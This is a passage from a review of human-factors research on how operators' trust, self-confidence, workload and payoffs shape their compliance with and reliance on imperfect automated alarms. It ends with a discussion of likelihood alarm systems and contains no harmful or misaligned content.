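For example, someone who reports a threat on 70% of threatening grids and 30% of harmless ones without a cue has a c of 0. If those figures rise to 90% and 60% after a red cue, c falls to −0.77 and compliance is 0.77. If they fall to 50% and 15% after a green cue, c rises to 0.52 and reliance is 0.52. A compliance or reliance score of zero means the cue made no difference. Unlike an agreement rate, this measure does not count people as following a cue when they reached the same answer independently.

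Compliance with red cues was above zero in both groups that differed in how often green cues were right (the NPV), and it did not depend on the NPV. Reliance on green cues did depend on how often red cues were right (the PPV). Green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups that differed in PPV, but people relied on them when red cues were right 95% of the time and did not rely on them at all when red cues were right 75% of the time. The group that did not rely on green cues had seen slightly fewer misses than the group that did. Response times showed the same asymmetry, but people's ratings of confidence in their decisions did not.

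Ignoring the green cue made people less accurate. Without cues, people in the two groups with the less reliable systems could be right about 76% of the time, so following a cue that was right 90% of the time would have helped them. People in all four groups would have distinguished threats from harmless grids better if they had always followed the cues.

The evidence that the NPV does not matter for compliance is weaker than the evidence that the PPV matters for reliance. With 15 people in each group, the PPV changed reliance by about 1.15 standard deviations. The study would have missed an effect of the NPV on compliance half that size about two times in three. Wiczorek and colleagues did not directly compare the two effects, so the evidence for the asymmetry is that one was significant and the other was not.

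### Noticeable errors or costly ones

In *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011), Rice and McCarley found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. One explanation they proposed for this asymmetry is that false alarms are more noticeable, because they interrupt people, while a miss may go unnoticed. The asymmetry weakened when their aid did not announce its false alarms in explicit messages.

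Wiczorek and colleagues made the two errors equally visible by showing a red or green cue on every trial and giving feedback that revealed every mistake. The asymmetry still appeared, so a difference in how the system displays its errors can't fully explain it. People might still pay more attention to red cues than to green ones and better remember when the red cues were wrong, but testing that would require a measure of attention.

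Another possibility is that people are more afraid of missing an event than of responding needlessly. This would make reliance sensitive to small drops in NPV. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless response, the two conditions given earlier imply that signals are worth answering once the PPV exceeds 0.05, but silence is worth relying on only when the NPV exceeds 0.95. Gérard and Manzey found in 2010 that lowering the PPV from 0.90 to 0.70 reduced compliance by about a quarter, and lowering the NPV from 0.98 to 0.93 reduced reliance by about as much.

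But fear of misses doesn't explain why false alarms affect reliance when the NPV is unchanged. Wiczorek and colleagues have to add that any failure lowers people's trust in the system, and that reliance is the first response to decline. This brings back a general opinion of the system, which the theory of two separate kinds of trust was meant to replace.

If fear of misses matters, the asymmetry should depend on how dangerous a miss seems. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this with 72 students and a similar digit search. They described the task to half of the participants as cancer screening with an alarm system, and to the rest as sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. Participants could give up 2 points to look at an image again before deciding. A wrong answer left them 20 points worse off than a right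 one, so another look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. The points were the same under both descriptions, so any effect of risk came from the description.

| System | PPV | NPV | Pattern of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.80 | "No target" cues checked more, at both levels of risk |
| False-alarm-prone | 0.60 | 0.80 | Both cues checked often under high risk, seldom under low risk |
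| Miss-prone | 0.80 | 0.60 | "No target" cues checked more, at both levels of risk |

False alarms led people to double-check "no target" cues only when the task sounded dangerous. With the neutral system, people checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even though both were equally accurate. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as evidence that fear of misses, rather than salience, explains the checking, but they say it does not settle the matter. The same preference appeared in the tissue task, where a "miss" should have had no special meaning. They suggest that the images still prompted people to search for a target.

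The significance tests support the role of risk less firmly than the pattern of averages does. The effect of risk differed between the three systems, but the difference was only just significant. The most direct test of the prediction was whether risk changed the balance between the two kinds of cue differently for each system, and that test was not significant.

The asymmetry does not appear in every study. Rice (2009) had people search aerial photographs and found that false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance, but each kind of error reduced both. In a simulated baggage-screening task, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* reports faster responses to targets with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, but no general asymmetry in speed or accuracy. The asymmetry therefore seems to depend on the task.

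### Eighty-eight people with high or low risk

Dixon, Wiczorek and their colleagues inferred trust from behaviour, so their results can't show whether trust connects errors to responses. Chancey and his colleagues collected trust ratings in the experiment for *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*. The 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft and responded to a system's signals as a secondary task. Each participant used two systems, one 90% reliable and the other 60% reliable. Half the participants were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. The errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. Participants rated their trust in each system's performance, process and purpose.

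| | Effect on compliance | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| More false alarms | Yes, and trust mediated it | None overall |
| More misses | None | Yes, but the evidence was against mediation by trust |

The effects on behaviour were as selective as Meyer's analysis predicts. False alarms did not reduce reliance overall, so the asymmetry was absent here too. However, trust carried only one of the two effects. More misses changed how far people relied on the system's silence, but apparently not by changing their trust.

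For misses, the researchers used a Bayesian analysis, which can support the absence of an effect because it compares how well the data fit models with and without mediation. The analysis favoured the model without mediation, which is stronger evidence against mediation than a non-significant test would be. How strongly such an analysis favours either model depends partly on the effect size the researchers consider plausible in advance.

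When the three bases of trust were analysed separately, trust in the system's purpose mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, and trust in its process mediated an effect of false alarms on reliance. Both results held only in the high-risk group. Since false alarms had no overall effect on reliance, something may have offset the indirect effect through trust in the process. More false alarms might lower that trust and so make people watch the instruments more when the system is silent, but the extra work of answering signals might leave them less time to do so. There might also be an overall effect too small to detect.

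These finer results need replication. Three bases of trust, two kinds of error, two responses and two levels of risk make 24 possible indirect effects, and if researchers tested them all at the usual 5% level, one false positive would be unsurprising. Each combination of error bias and risk also contained only about 22 people if the groups were equal. With 22 people, the correlation between changes in trust and changes in behaviour must reach about 0.42 to be significant, so mediation could easily appear in the high-risk group and not in the low-risk one by chance. To show that risk matters, researchers would have to test whether mediation differs between the two groups.

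### From performance to purpose

Chancey's 2016 dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, describes the same design with 88 people and reports the same two indirect effects under high risk. It also includes a serial mediation analysis, which tests whether a cause works through several mediators in order. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance through a sequence of trust factors that began with performance. Misses did not affect reliance through any of these factors.

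In such a sequence, an operator first notices that the alarm performs badly, then thinks less of how it works or why its designers built it, and so changes their behaviour. This would explain how error rates can affect trust in purpose, even though errors give no direct information about purpose. However, the order comes from theory, and a different order might fit the data nearly as well if the same person rates all three bases of trust at about the same time, because those ratings will tend to rise and fall together.

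Trust in purpose is also easier to distinguish from perceived reliability than trust in performance. But the purpose items come from the faith section of Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, and people who say they have faith in an alarm may be close to saying they intend to respond to it. The scale may therefore measure less of what people believe about the alarm and more of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

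### A choice and a risk

Chancey and his colleagues propose that trust mediates the effect of reliability on operators' responses only when the operator faces a salient choice about whether to depend on the system and there is some risk. A signal creates such a choice because it interrupts the operator, who then has to leave the main task or ignore the signal. When the system is silent, nothing prompts the operator to choose. An operator who relies on the silence carries on with the main task, and one who doesn't glances at the raw data more often, perhaps without ever deciding to. If trust affects behaviour by influencing decisions, it has much more opportunity to do so when an alarm sounds.

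The experiment varied risk but did not vary the salience of the choice separately from the type of output. Signals also differ from silences in other ways, and misses may be harder to notice and so lower trust less. A direct test would make operators choose during silence, for instance by asking them to accept or reject an explicit "all clear" message. Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment came close, since people could pay to check a "no target" cue, but it did not include trust ratings.

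Under high risk, false alarms also seemed to affect reliance through trust in the process, which is hard to reconcile with the first condition. If silence offers operators no real choice, trust should have little influence on reliance, whatever caused that trust to change. If that result holds up, trust can guide what operators do during silence, and what is absent for misses is more likely the effect of errors on trust than the effect of trust on reliance.

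The condition about risk follows almost directly from Lee and See's definition of trust, which concerns situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. But the two accounts of the experiment describe the risk differently. In the dissertation, operators must recognise the risk of not depending on the system, such as leaving a fire unattended. The article refers to a risk for dependence, which could mean the danger of turning away from the main task for a false alarm. The difference matters because operators have reason to answer even an alarm they distrust if ignoring a true one is dangerous, but they need some confidence in an alarm before they act if answering a false one is dangerous.

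More risk therefore cannot always mean more mediation by trust. In the earlier calculation, where a miss was 19 times as bad as a needless response, answering was worthwhile at a PPV of 0.05. Operators who weigh the errors that way will answer nearly every alarm, leaving almost no variation in compliance for trust to explain. Trust should matter most at an intermediate level of risk, where an error would do harm but the right response is still in doubt. Testing this requires at least three levels of risk.

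### Whether there are two kinds of trust

Chancey and his colleagues conclude that the distinction between compliance and reliance does not reflect two types of trust. Their evidence counts against the original proposal. If that proposal were right, trust would have carried the effect of misses on reliance, as it carried the effect of false alarms on compliance. The evidence also undermines any training programme that assumes operators who rely too much on the absence of an alarm must trust the system too much.

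Wiczorek and colleagues appear to disagree, describing compliance and reliance as two related but separate types of trust. Much of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. They call the behaviours themselves trust, so any difference between the behaviours counts as a difference between types of trust. Chancey and colleagues measured trust by asking people for ratings, so they could find that behaviour changed without trust playing a corresponding role.

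Their ratings covered the bases of trust in the system but did not separate trust in its signals from trust in its silences. An operator with two distinct attitudes would have had to combine them into one answer, so the ratings could be a poor measure of trust in silences and might not show an effect of misses through that kind of trust. The Berlin experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey collected separate ratings for alarms and silences, but its mediation analysis used only the ratings of alarms.

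Operators can respond selectively to false alarms and misses without having two kinds of trust. They only need separate beliefs about how often the alarm's signals and silences are right. Someone who thinks the signals are often wrong but the silences are nearly always right has reason to check the signals and ignore the silences, whatever their attitude towards the alarm. To show that a second kind of trust exists, researchers would need to find that, among operators who agree on how often the silences are right (the NPV), those who trust the silences more look at the raw data less.

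## What guides responses besides trust

Even an operator with accurate beliefs about an alarm's signals and silences has to decide how to respond to them, and that decision depends on the consequences of each possible mistake. Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical-plant experiment in Berlin is a good test of how far calculation alone explains responses, because participants earned points and had no way to check whether the alarm lights were right.

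### The threshold in the Berlin experiment

Each decision about a container gained or lost 2 points. Write k for the points that a participant lost on the ordering task by stopping to click "repair". When a red light came on, the expected points were:

clicking: 2 × PPV − 2 × (1 − PPV) − k = 4 × PPV − 2 − k

not clicking: 2 × (1 − PPV) − 2 × PPV = 2 − 4 × PPV

Clicking is the better choice when

PPV > 0.5 + k/8

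Participants had 15 seconds for each order and earned 1.5 points if it was correct, so a second of their time was worth roughly 0.1 points. If a click took one second, the threshold would be about 0.51, and if it made them miss a whole order, the threshold would be 0.69. The prediction therefore hardly depends on the exact value of k. People should start answering red lights at a PPV between 0.50 and 0.70, which is where the response rate jumped.

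Trust rose over the same interval, so either calculation or trust could explain the jump. In the lower half of the range, responses rose while trust fell, which calculation explains better than trust does.

The fit isn't perfect, because a participant who knew the PPV should have ignored every red light at 0.10 and 0.30, yet the response rate already climbed between 0.10 and 0.50. Errors in estimating the PPV could explain this. If people's estimates scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 8% of people would place a PPV of 0.30 above the threshold of 0.51, compared with 47% at 0.50 and 90% at 0.70. The group average would then rise gradually even if each person followed an all-or-nothing rule.

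The fit also does not show that participants did the calculation. During practice, a sound followed every wrong decision, so they could have learned by trial and error whether clicking on red was usually right. Habits learned this way would produce much the same responses as calculation and, like calculation, would not require any attitude towards the alarm.

### Matching the odds

People sometimes respond to alarms at about the rate that the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. For example, they respond to about 30% of alarms when the PPV is 0.30. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites a 1995 paper by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton for this pattern, and adds that the two rates usually don't match exactly because people tend to underestimate how reliable a system is.

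Matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell true signals from false ones. If 30% of signals are true and someone responds to a random 30% of them, they answer a true signal 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and ignore a false one 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). They are therefore right 58% of the time, while someone who never responds is right 70% of the time. The last column below uses the Berlin payoffs with k set to zero.

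| PPV | Right with the better fixed rule | Right with matching | Points lost per red light by matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% (never respond) | 82% | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 70% (never respond) | 58% | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 50% (either) | 50% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 70% (always respond) | 58% | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 90% (always respond) | 82% | 0.32 |

With a PPV of 0.30, a participant in Berlin would have seen about 46 red lights in each 13-minute block. Matching would have lost the participant about 22 points per block, the value of 15 correct orders.

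Matching doesn't describe the upper half of the Berlin results. At a PPV of 0.70, matching would mean answering 70% of red lights, but people answered more than 90%. In the lower half, group averages can't show whether people matched. An average of 30% could come from people who each answered three lights in ten, or from a group in which three people in ten answered every light and the rest answered none. Telling these apart requires each person's response rate.

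### The chance to check

Some operators who appear to be matching may instead be checking the raw data. Suppose an operator checks the data for every container with a red light and repairs only the faulty ones. That operator repairs a share of these containers equal to the PPV, as someone who is matching would, but is right every time. In experiments that allow checking, a response rate close to the PPV is therefore weak evidence of matching unless the researcher also reports how often people were right.

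Whether a check is worthwhile is again a matter of cost. If checking costs c points and always reveals the truth, it earns 2 − c. The better of the two fixed rules earns 4 × PPV − 2 when the PPV is above 0.5 and 2 − 4 × PPV when it is below, so checking pays when

c < 4 × (PPV or 1 − PPV, whichever is smaller)

At 0.1 points per second, a Berlin participant with access to raw data should have spent up to 4 seconds checking an alarm with a PPV of 0.90, 12 seconds at 0.70 and 20 seconds at 0.50. Moving the raw data to a more convenient screen could therefore change how often operators act on an alarm without checking it, even if their trust in the alarm stayed the same.

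*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, who decided whether to close a school. Closing was the right choice if more than six inches of snow fell. An automated forecast was right 70% or 90% of the time, and some participants also saw the raw data behind it. In the first experiment, the forecasts failed because weather is hard to predict, so the data agreed with the forecast even when it was wrong. In the second, the algorithm miscalculated, and someone who studied the data could catch the mistake.

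Trust, dependence and accuracy all rose with reliability. Raw data tended to help most when reliability was lower, though Short describes this only as a trend. This fits the formula, since a check is worth up to three times as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. People reported high trust in the forecasts at both levels of reliability, with or without the data, but they tended to depend on the 90% forecasts less than they should have.

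The snow task also shows why dependence should vary from one output to the next. A two-inch error matters if the forecast is five inches and seven fall, but not if the forecast is two and four fall. A sensible user would follow a forecast of one inch without hesitation and think harder about a forecast of five, while holding the same opinion of the system in both cases.

People also check advice against rules they already know. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an earlier experiment in which people steered a ship away from collisions using an aid that was right 87% of the time. They followed its advice 71% of the time overall, but 89% of the time when it recommended turning right, which agreed with the navigation rules they had learned, and only 63% of the time when it recommended turning left. The people and the aid were the same in both cases, so general trust in the aid can't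 account for the 26-point gap. The rule to turn right was a poor guide in these cases, and people who preferred it to the aid passed much closer to the other ship.

### Self-confidence

A person deciding whether to follow an aid has to consider how well they would do alone. If they are right with probability a and the aid with probability r, following the aid without checking makes them right more often only when r is greater than a. Trust in the aid's performance concerns r, and self-confidence concerns a. The balance between trust and self-confidence mattered in Lee and Moray's plant experiments and in Victor Riley's work in the 1990s.

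Patton tested this idea in three experiments on aids that people could switch on or off. In the first, 155 students matched package codes while dispatching trucks as they filled up. They could choose to use an alert that announced when a truck was full and was right for 13 trucks in 15. Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it once trusted it as much as those who chose it twice. Self-confidence was highest among students who never used the alert, lower among those who used it once, and lowest among those who used it twice.

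Self-confidence did not track ability closely. When the package codes were harder to match, students dispatched 57% of trucks on time instead of 63%, but their confidence hardly changed, and neither did how often they chose the alert change significantly. In the second experiment, 50 people tried to identify a hostile ship among others on a screen. Their accuracy without the aid was unrelated to how often they switched it on (r = 0.007). People seem to act on what they believe about their own ability, which can be wrong.

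The third experiment, which used the same ship task with 86 people, comes closest to showing behaviour changing while trust stays fixed. One group of 41 chose whether to use the aid with two ships on the screen and again with 15. Their average trust was 3.20 with two ships and 3.21 with 15, while their self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. They switched the aid on in 45% of trials with two ships and in 70% or 73% with 15 (the dissertation gives both figures). Yet the aid was probably less accurate with 15 ships, since its accuracy in the second experiment had dropped from 89% with five ships to 62% with 20. People used it more because they had become less sure of themselves, or because there was more to watch.

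Across all blocks in which people had a choice, use of the aid correlated at 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. The reported p values are probably too low, because a correlation of 0.12 among 86 people would reach the reported p value of 0.04 only if the analysis counted each person several times. In a regression that included the number of ships, self-confidence still predicted use but trust no longer did. However, participants rated their trust and self-confidence after making their choices, so a hard block may have lowered their confidence, rather than low confidence leading them to use the aid.

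These results concern the decision to switch an aid on, which people can make without hurrying. Patton notes that a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, in which the aid was always present, found the reverse: trust, but not self-confidence, affected how much people relied on the aid. An alarm that nobody can switch off is more like the aid in that experiment.

### Workload

Higher workload should reduce compliance with alarms that add work and increase dependence on automation that removes it. A busy operator loses more by leaving the main task to answer an alarm, which raises k and the threshold for responding, but also saves more effort by handing a whole task over to automation.

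*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, tested automation of the second kind. Seventeen Army aviators performed four simulated flight tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, and the aviators completed the Jian checklist after each trial.

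Trust ratings did not predict how long aviators left the automation on, whether they handed over a task, or whether they accepted a prompt. Workload ratings did predict whether they accepted a prompt, averaging 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. Whether aviators handed over a task without a prompt depended even more on which task it was.

| Task | Aviator handed it over unprompted |
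|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 occasions |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 |
| Communications | 25 of 68 |
| Monitoring systems | 24 of 68 |

Ranes and colleagues speculate that aviators handed over the first two tasks more often because those tasks demand continuous attention. A single trust score per trial cannot explain differences between tasks within that trial. However, an aviator might have trusted the tracking automation more than the radio automation, a difference the checklist might not have measured.

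Ranes and colleagues describe the results as a gap between belief and behaviour. But with 17 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. It is also a poor test of whether trust carries the effect of reliability, because reliability did not significantly affect how much the aviators used the automation.

Workload may also affect how strongly trust influences behaviour. Short cites a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues in which trust predicted dependence better when workload was low. Time pressure would explain this, since people with no time to consult the raw data have to rely on the automation whether or not they trust it. Patton's literature review describes an example, a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people under higher workload trusted the automation less but also spent less time looking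 at the task it was handling.

Task difficulty also affects how much people depend on an aid, because both the person and the aid can fail on hard problems. In Patton's ship task, people used the aid more when the screen was crowded. In the second experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed the aid's advice less on the harder collision problems. The paper's explanation is that the aid made more mistakes on those problems and lost people's trust. A harder task seems to increase dependence by lowering people's self-confidence and reduce it by lowering their trust in the aid. Which effect is larger depends on how noticeable the aid's mistakes are.

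### Sense of agency

In the balloon experiment described earlier, the sense of agency accounted for about a fifth of the effect of reliability on risk-taking. According to the leading theory of agency, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares it with what happens, and a close match produces a feeling of control. A warning system that works well makes results easier to predict, so it should strengthen that feeling.

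*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* varied reliability only by changing how often the system missed. A warning flashed on 20%, 50% or 80% of balloons, and participants knew the rate before each balloon. Between the 20% and 80% rates, the average agency rating rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the average number of pumps rose from 32.5 to 37.4.

A participant who calculated the risk would also have pumped more when warnings were more frequent. When a warning came, the balloon was always 45% to 55% of the way to bursting. If it came at the 25th pump, the balloon would burst between about the 45th and the 56th, whereas without a warning the limit could be anywhere from 20 to 80. Participants could therefore use a warning to judge how far they could safely go. Such calculation could explain much of the four-fifths of the effect that did not pass through the sense of agency.

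The remaining fifth is also uncertain. Participants rated their sense of agency after they had finished pumping each balloon, and inflating a balloon a long way without bursting it might have made them feel in control, rather than the reverse. In a companion experiment with 43 people, the researchers varied how much of the task the computer took over. The largest step in agency ratings was from 4.6 with little automation to 5.1 with none, but the number of pumps did not change significantly between those conditions.

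The direction of the effect may also depend on the type of error. The article cites earlier work by Vantrepotte and colleagues, who varied false alarms and found that people felt more agency when the system was less reliable. A sense of agency may plausibly influence how people respond to alarms, but nobody has yet shown that it affects compliance or reliance, or measured it alongside trust.

### How closely trust and behaviour agree across people

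Trust may not strongly guide behaviour, because how much people trust a system is only weakly related to how much they depend on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Patton's dissertation lists 25 such correlations from earlier research, ranging from −0.23 (in a sample of 18) to 0.71 (in a sample of six). The dissertation puts the average at 0.15, and weighting the correlations by sample size gives 0.16. Differences in trust therefore account for between 2% and 3% of the variation in dependence.

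The average combines 25 correlations from very different situations. Among 360 people in one study, trust correlated with compliance at 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and at 0.09 when it did more. In another set of samples, with 58 and 98 people, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.20. Some of the 25 correlations come from the same people, so they are not all independent.

Trust may be more closely related to where people look. In Patton's dissertation, people who trusted the automation more tended to spend less time watching it, with an average correlation of −0.31. This average combines only three correlations, from samples of 35 and six people. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), from NASA's Langley Research Center and Old Dominion University, adds some support.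 It pooled three experiments and found that people with more trust in the automation's performance looked less often at the task it was monitoring. It found no such relation for trust in the automation's process or purpose.

Performance is the basis of trust closest to perceived reliability, so this finding may reflect a belief about how often the automation is right. It contrasts with the 88-person flight experiment, where trust in the system's process carried an effect on reliance under high risk. Operators who don't rely on the system's silence can respond in ways other than looking at the raw data, so measures of raw-data checking and of reliance on silence may give different results.

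Field evidence is scarcer. In four British signalling centres, researchers watched experienced railway signallers for 90 minutes at a time and recorded when they monitored the automatic route-setting system, intervened, planned, communicated or did nothing connected with signalling. Signallers worked quite differently from one another even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. Those who differed in how often they intervened, or in how much time they spent away from signalling, also differed on some dimensions of trust in a questionnaire.

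Signallers' behaviour was more strongly related to how well they felt they understood the automation than to their views of its reliability and competence, which dominate in laboratory studies. One likely reason is that railways install only highly reliable signalling systems, so signallers' opinions about reliability vary too little to correlate with their behaviour. The observations can't show whether understanding led signallers to leave the system alone or whether working with it more closely changed how they understood it.

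### Why trust could still matter within a person

A correlation across people compares trusting people with distrustful ones, but the mediation claim is about how one person's responses change when an alarm's errors change that person's trust. In the invented figures below, four operators each use a worse alarm and then a better one.

| Operator | Trust, worse alarm | Trust, better alarm | Signals answered, worse alarm | Signals answered, better alarm |
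|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 70% | 75% |
| B | 50 | 60 | 50% | 55% |
| C | 50 | 80 | 50% | 65% |
| D | 30 | 60 | 70% | 85% |

With either alarm, the correlation between trust and answering across the four operators is zero. D, for example, trusts the worse alarm least but answers as many of its signals as A does, perhaps out of caution. Within each operator, however, answering rises by half a point for every extra point of trust. With the better alarm, average trust is 20 points higher and average answering is 10 points higher, so trust accounts for the alarm's entire effect on answering. The correlation across operators does not show this because differences in their caution, workload and skill obscure the effect of trust.

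This argument protects the mediation claim in experiments that compare each person with themselves, but not in experiments like the one in Berlin, where a weak relation between trust and responses across people means a small b.

The indirect effect need not be negligible even if b is small, because reliability affects trust so strongly. Patton and Wickens also found that, in experiments that varied reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Suppose a better aid raises trust by one standard deviation and dependence by half of one. Using the average correlation of 0.16 as a rough value for b, the indirect effect is 0.16 of a standard deviation, or about a third of the total. This estimate may be too high because it treats a correlation as entirely causal, but noise in the trust ratings could make it too low.

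The same finding counts against trust being the main mediator. If behaviour simply followed trust, people would have to respond rather weakly to large changes in their own trust. More likely, some of the change in trust does not affect behaviour, because self-confidence, workload or a habit of checking keeps people doing what they did before.

Evidence from within individuals is mixed. In the flight-simulator and swarm experiments, trust carried some of the effect of reliability on responses. But Holland and colleagues found that dependence changed while trust stayed level, contrary to what one would expect if trust had to change first.

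## Systems that tell operators how reliable they are

In most of these experiments, people had to work out a system's reliability from its errors. That takes many trials, as well as feedback that operators often don't get on the job. A designer can instead have the system display its reliability. The display might change operators' responses by changing their trust, or simply by giving them a better estimate of how likely the system is to be right.

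### Stated once or case by case

A system can tell operators its overall reliability, such as "75% of recommendations are correct", so that they don't have to keep a tally themselves. It can also give a figure for each output, which operators couldn't get from a tally of overall accuracy. For example, an aid that is right 75% of the time might be right 90% of the time in easy cases and 60% in hard ones, and an operator who knows only the average can't tell which rate applies to a given recommendation.

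A designer who states a single figure has to choose which one. Suppose that 30 of 100 containers are faulty, and that an alarm signals for 29 of those and for 39 of the 70 sound ones. All of these statements about the alarm are true:

- It catches 97% of faults.
- Its silences are right 97% of the time.
- 60% of its outputs are correct.
- 43% of its signals are true.

The last figure, the positive predictive value (PPV), is the only one an operator can use to judge whether a signal is worth answering. An operator who mistakes the hit rate for the PPV will think a signal is more than twice as likely to be true as it really is.

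Stated reliability could also help test the mediation claim. An experimenter could give two groups the same alarm with the same errors but state a different PPV to each. Any difference in their responses would then come from the statement. Beliefs about the PPV might not explain the whole difference, though, because people may see a system that reports its limits as honest and so trust it more on the basis of purpose.

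### Two thresholds on one scale

A likelihood alarm system is an alarm with more than two states, which indicate how probable the critical event is. Like any alarm, it measures something, such as the molecular weight of a chemical in a container. Faulty containers give higher readings on average, but the readings are noisy, so some sound containers read higher than some faulty ones. A binary alarm has one threshold and signals whenever a reading exceeds it. Designers usually set the threshold low to avoid misses, which causes many false alarms. In some air traffic control systems that detect conflicts between aircraft, more than half of the alarms may be false, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007).

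A likelihood alarm system keeps the low threshold and adds a higher one. A reading between the two thresholds produces a warning, and a reading above both produces an alarm. Write H₁ and F₁ for the shares of faulty and sound containers whose readings exceed the lower threshold, and H₂ and F₂ for the shares that exceed the higher one. The PPV of an alarm follows from the formula given earlier, with H₂ and F₂ in place of H and F. For a warning, only the readings between the two thresholds count. With p as the share of faulty containers,

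PPV of a warning = (H₁ − H₂) × p / [(H₁ − H₂) × p + (F₁ − F₂) × (1 − p)]

Adding a higher threshold to the alarm described above, so that H₂ is 0.47 and F₂ is 0.03, gives these results for 100 containers:

| Display | Containers | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0.03 |
| Amber warning | 52 | 15 | 37 | 0.29 |
| Red alarm | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.88 |
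| Amber and red together (the binary alarm) | 68 | 29 | 39 | 0.43 |

The second threshold turns 37 of the 39 false alarms into false warnings, though the sensor is no better than before. A binary alarm uses the same reading but does not show how far that reading exceeded the threshold.

### Sixty people with two or three lights

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tested a system of this kind in the simulated chemical plant from their earlier Berlin experiment. They randomly assigned 60 people to a binary or a three-state alarm and let half of each group check the raw data before deciding. The check showed a picture with 15 marks for a sound container and 16 for a faulty one, so it removed all doubt. Participants lost 2 points for each wrong decision about a container and gained 1.5 for each correct chemical order.

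Everyone practised on 60 containers, with a sound after each mistake, and then did both tasks together for 100 containers. The amber light came with a message that the molecular weight was "possibly too high". The system never gave the chance of a fault as a number, so people had to learn from practice how often the amber light meant a fault.

| | Binary alarm, red | Three-state, amber | Three-state, red |
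|---|---|---|---|
| No check available: answered | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Check available: answered without checking | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Check available: checked first | 92% | 92% | 37% |

(The paper also gives 70% for the first figure.)

People who could not check made fewer wrong decisions with the three-state alarm. When people could check, the two groups made equally few wrong decisions. People with the three-state alarm also completed more chemical orders, whether or not they could check, presumably because they spent less time on the lights.

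The points show how much of this improvement came from the extra information. A signal was worth answering only if its PPV was above about 0.5. With the binary alarm, the best policy was therefore to ignore every signal, which would give 30 wrong decisions in 100. With the three-state alarm, it was to answer red and ignore amber, which would give 18. People's actual response rates imply about 37 and 25 wrong decisions, assuming they answered true and false signals of the same colour equally often and never acted on green. Both groups therefore made about seven more mistakes than they had to, and the second threshold accounts for the gap of 12 between them. Wiczorek and Manzey regard the 67% response rate to the binary alarm as too low, an instance of the "cry wolf" effect in which false alarms teach people to ignore true ones, but it was too high for the points on offer.

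Participants rated their trust in the whole system before and after the main block. Those with the three-state alarm trusted it more (p = 0.003). Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people don't count a false warning as an error, since a warning means only that there may be a fault. If so, trust depends on the wording of a system's mistakes as well as their number. But Wiczorek and Manzey did not ask participants how reliable they thought the system was.

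The display therefore changed both trust and behaviour, but higher trust did not come with more responses. When people could not check the alarms, they trusted the three-state alarm more than the binary one but answered fewer of its signals overall (47% compared with 67%). Being able to check also raised trust (p < 0.001), but it cut direct answers to the binary alarm from 67% to 1%. Wiczorek and Manzey note that a check that shows for certain whether an alarm is correct removes the uncertainty that Lee and See's definition of trust requires, so people who could check may have been rating something other than trust.

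Wiczorek and Manzey compared the groups on trust and on responses separately and did not test mediation. If they had tested it for the overall response rate, and trust made people answer more, the indirect effect would have been positive and the total effect negative, so trust would have worked against the fall in responses. A single rating of the system also can't explain why people answered 99% of its red lights and 31% of its amber ones. People could have held a separate attitude to each colour, but they answered amber lights at close to the rate at which those lights were true (29%), so knowing the odds would be enough to explain their responses.

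### More states or a stricter alarm

People also distinguished between the states in other experiments. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people with a likelihood alarm responded to fewer signals overall but to more of the true ones, particularly under high workload. Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit with a cockpit traffic display, but their system graded its alerts by the distance between aircraft, and Wiczorek and Manzey doubt that it counts as a likelihood alarm.

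In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulation*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) compared two-state and three-state alarms at the University of Idaho. Sixty students kept water flowing at the right level and temperature in one simulation while watching for two faults in another. They could ignore a signal or acknowledge it to see the indicators for a diagnosis. One fault could make the indicators for the other misleading.

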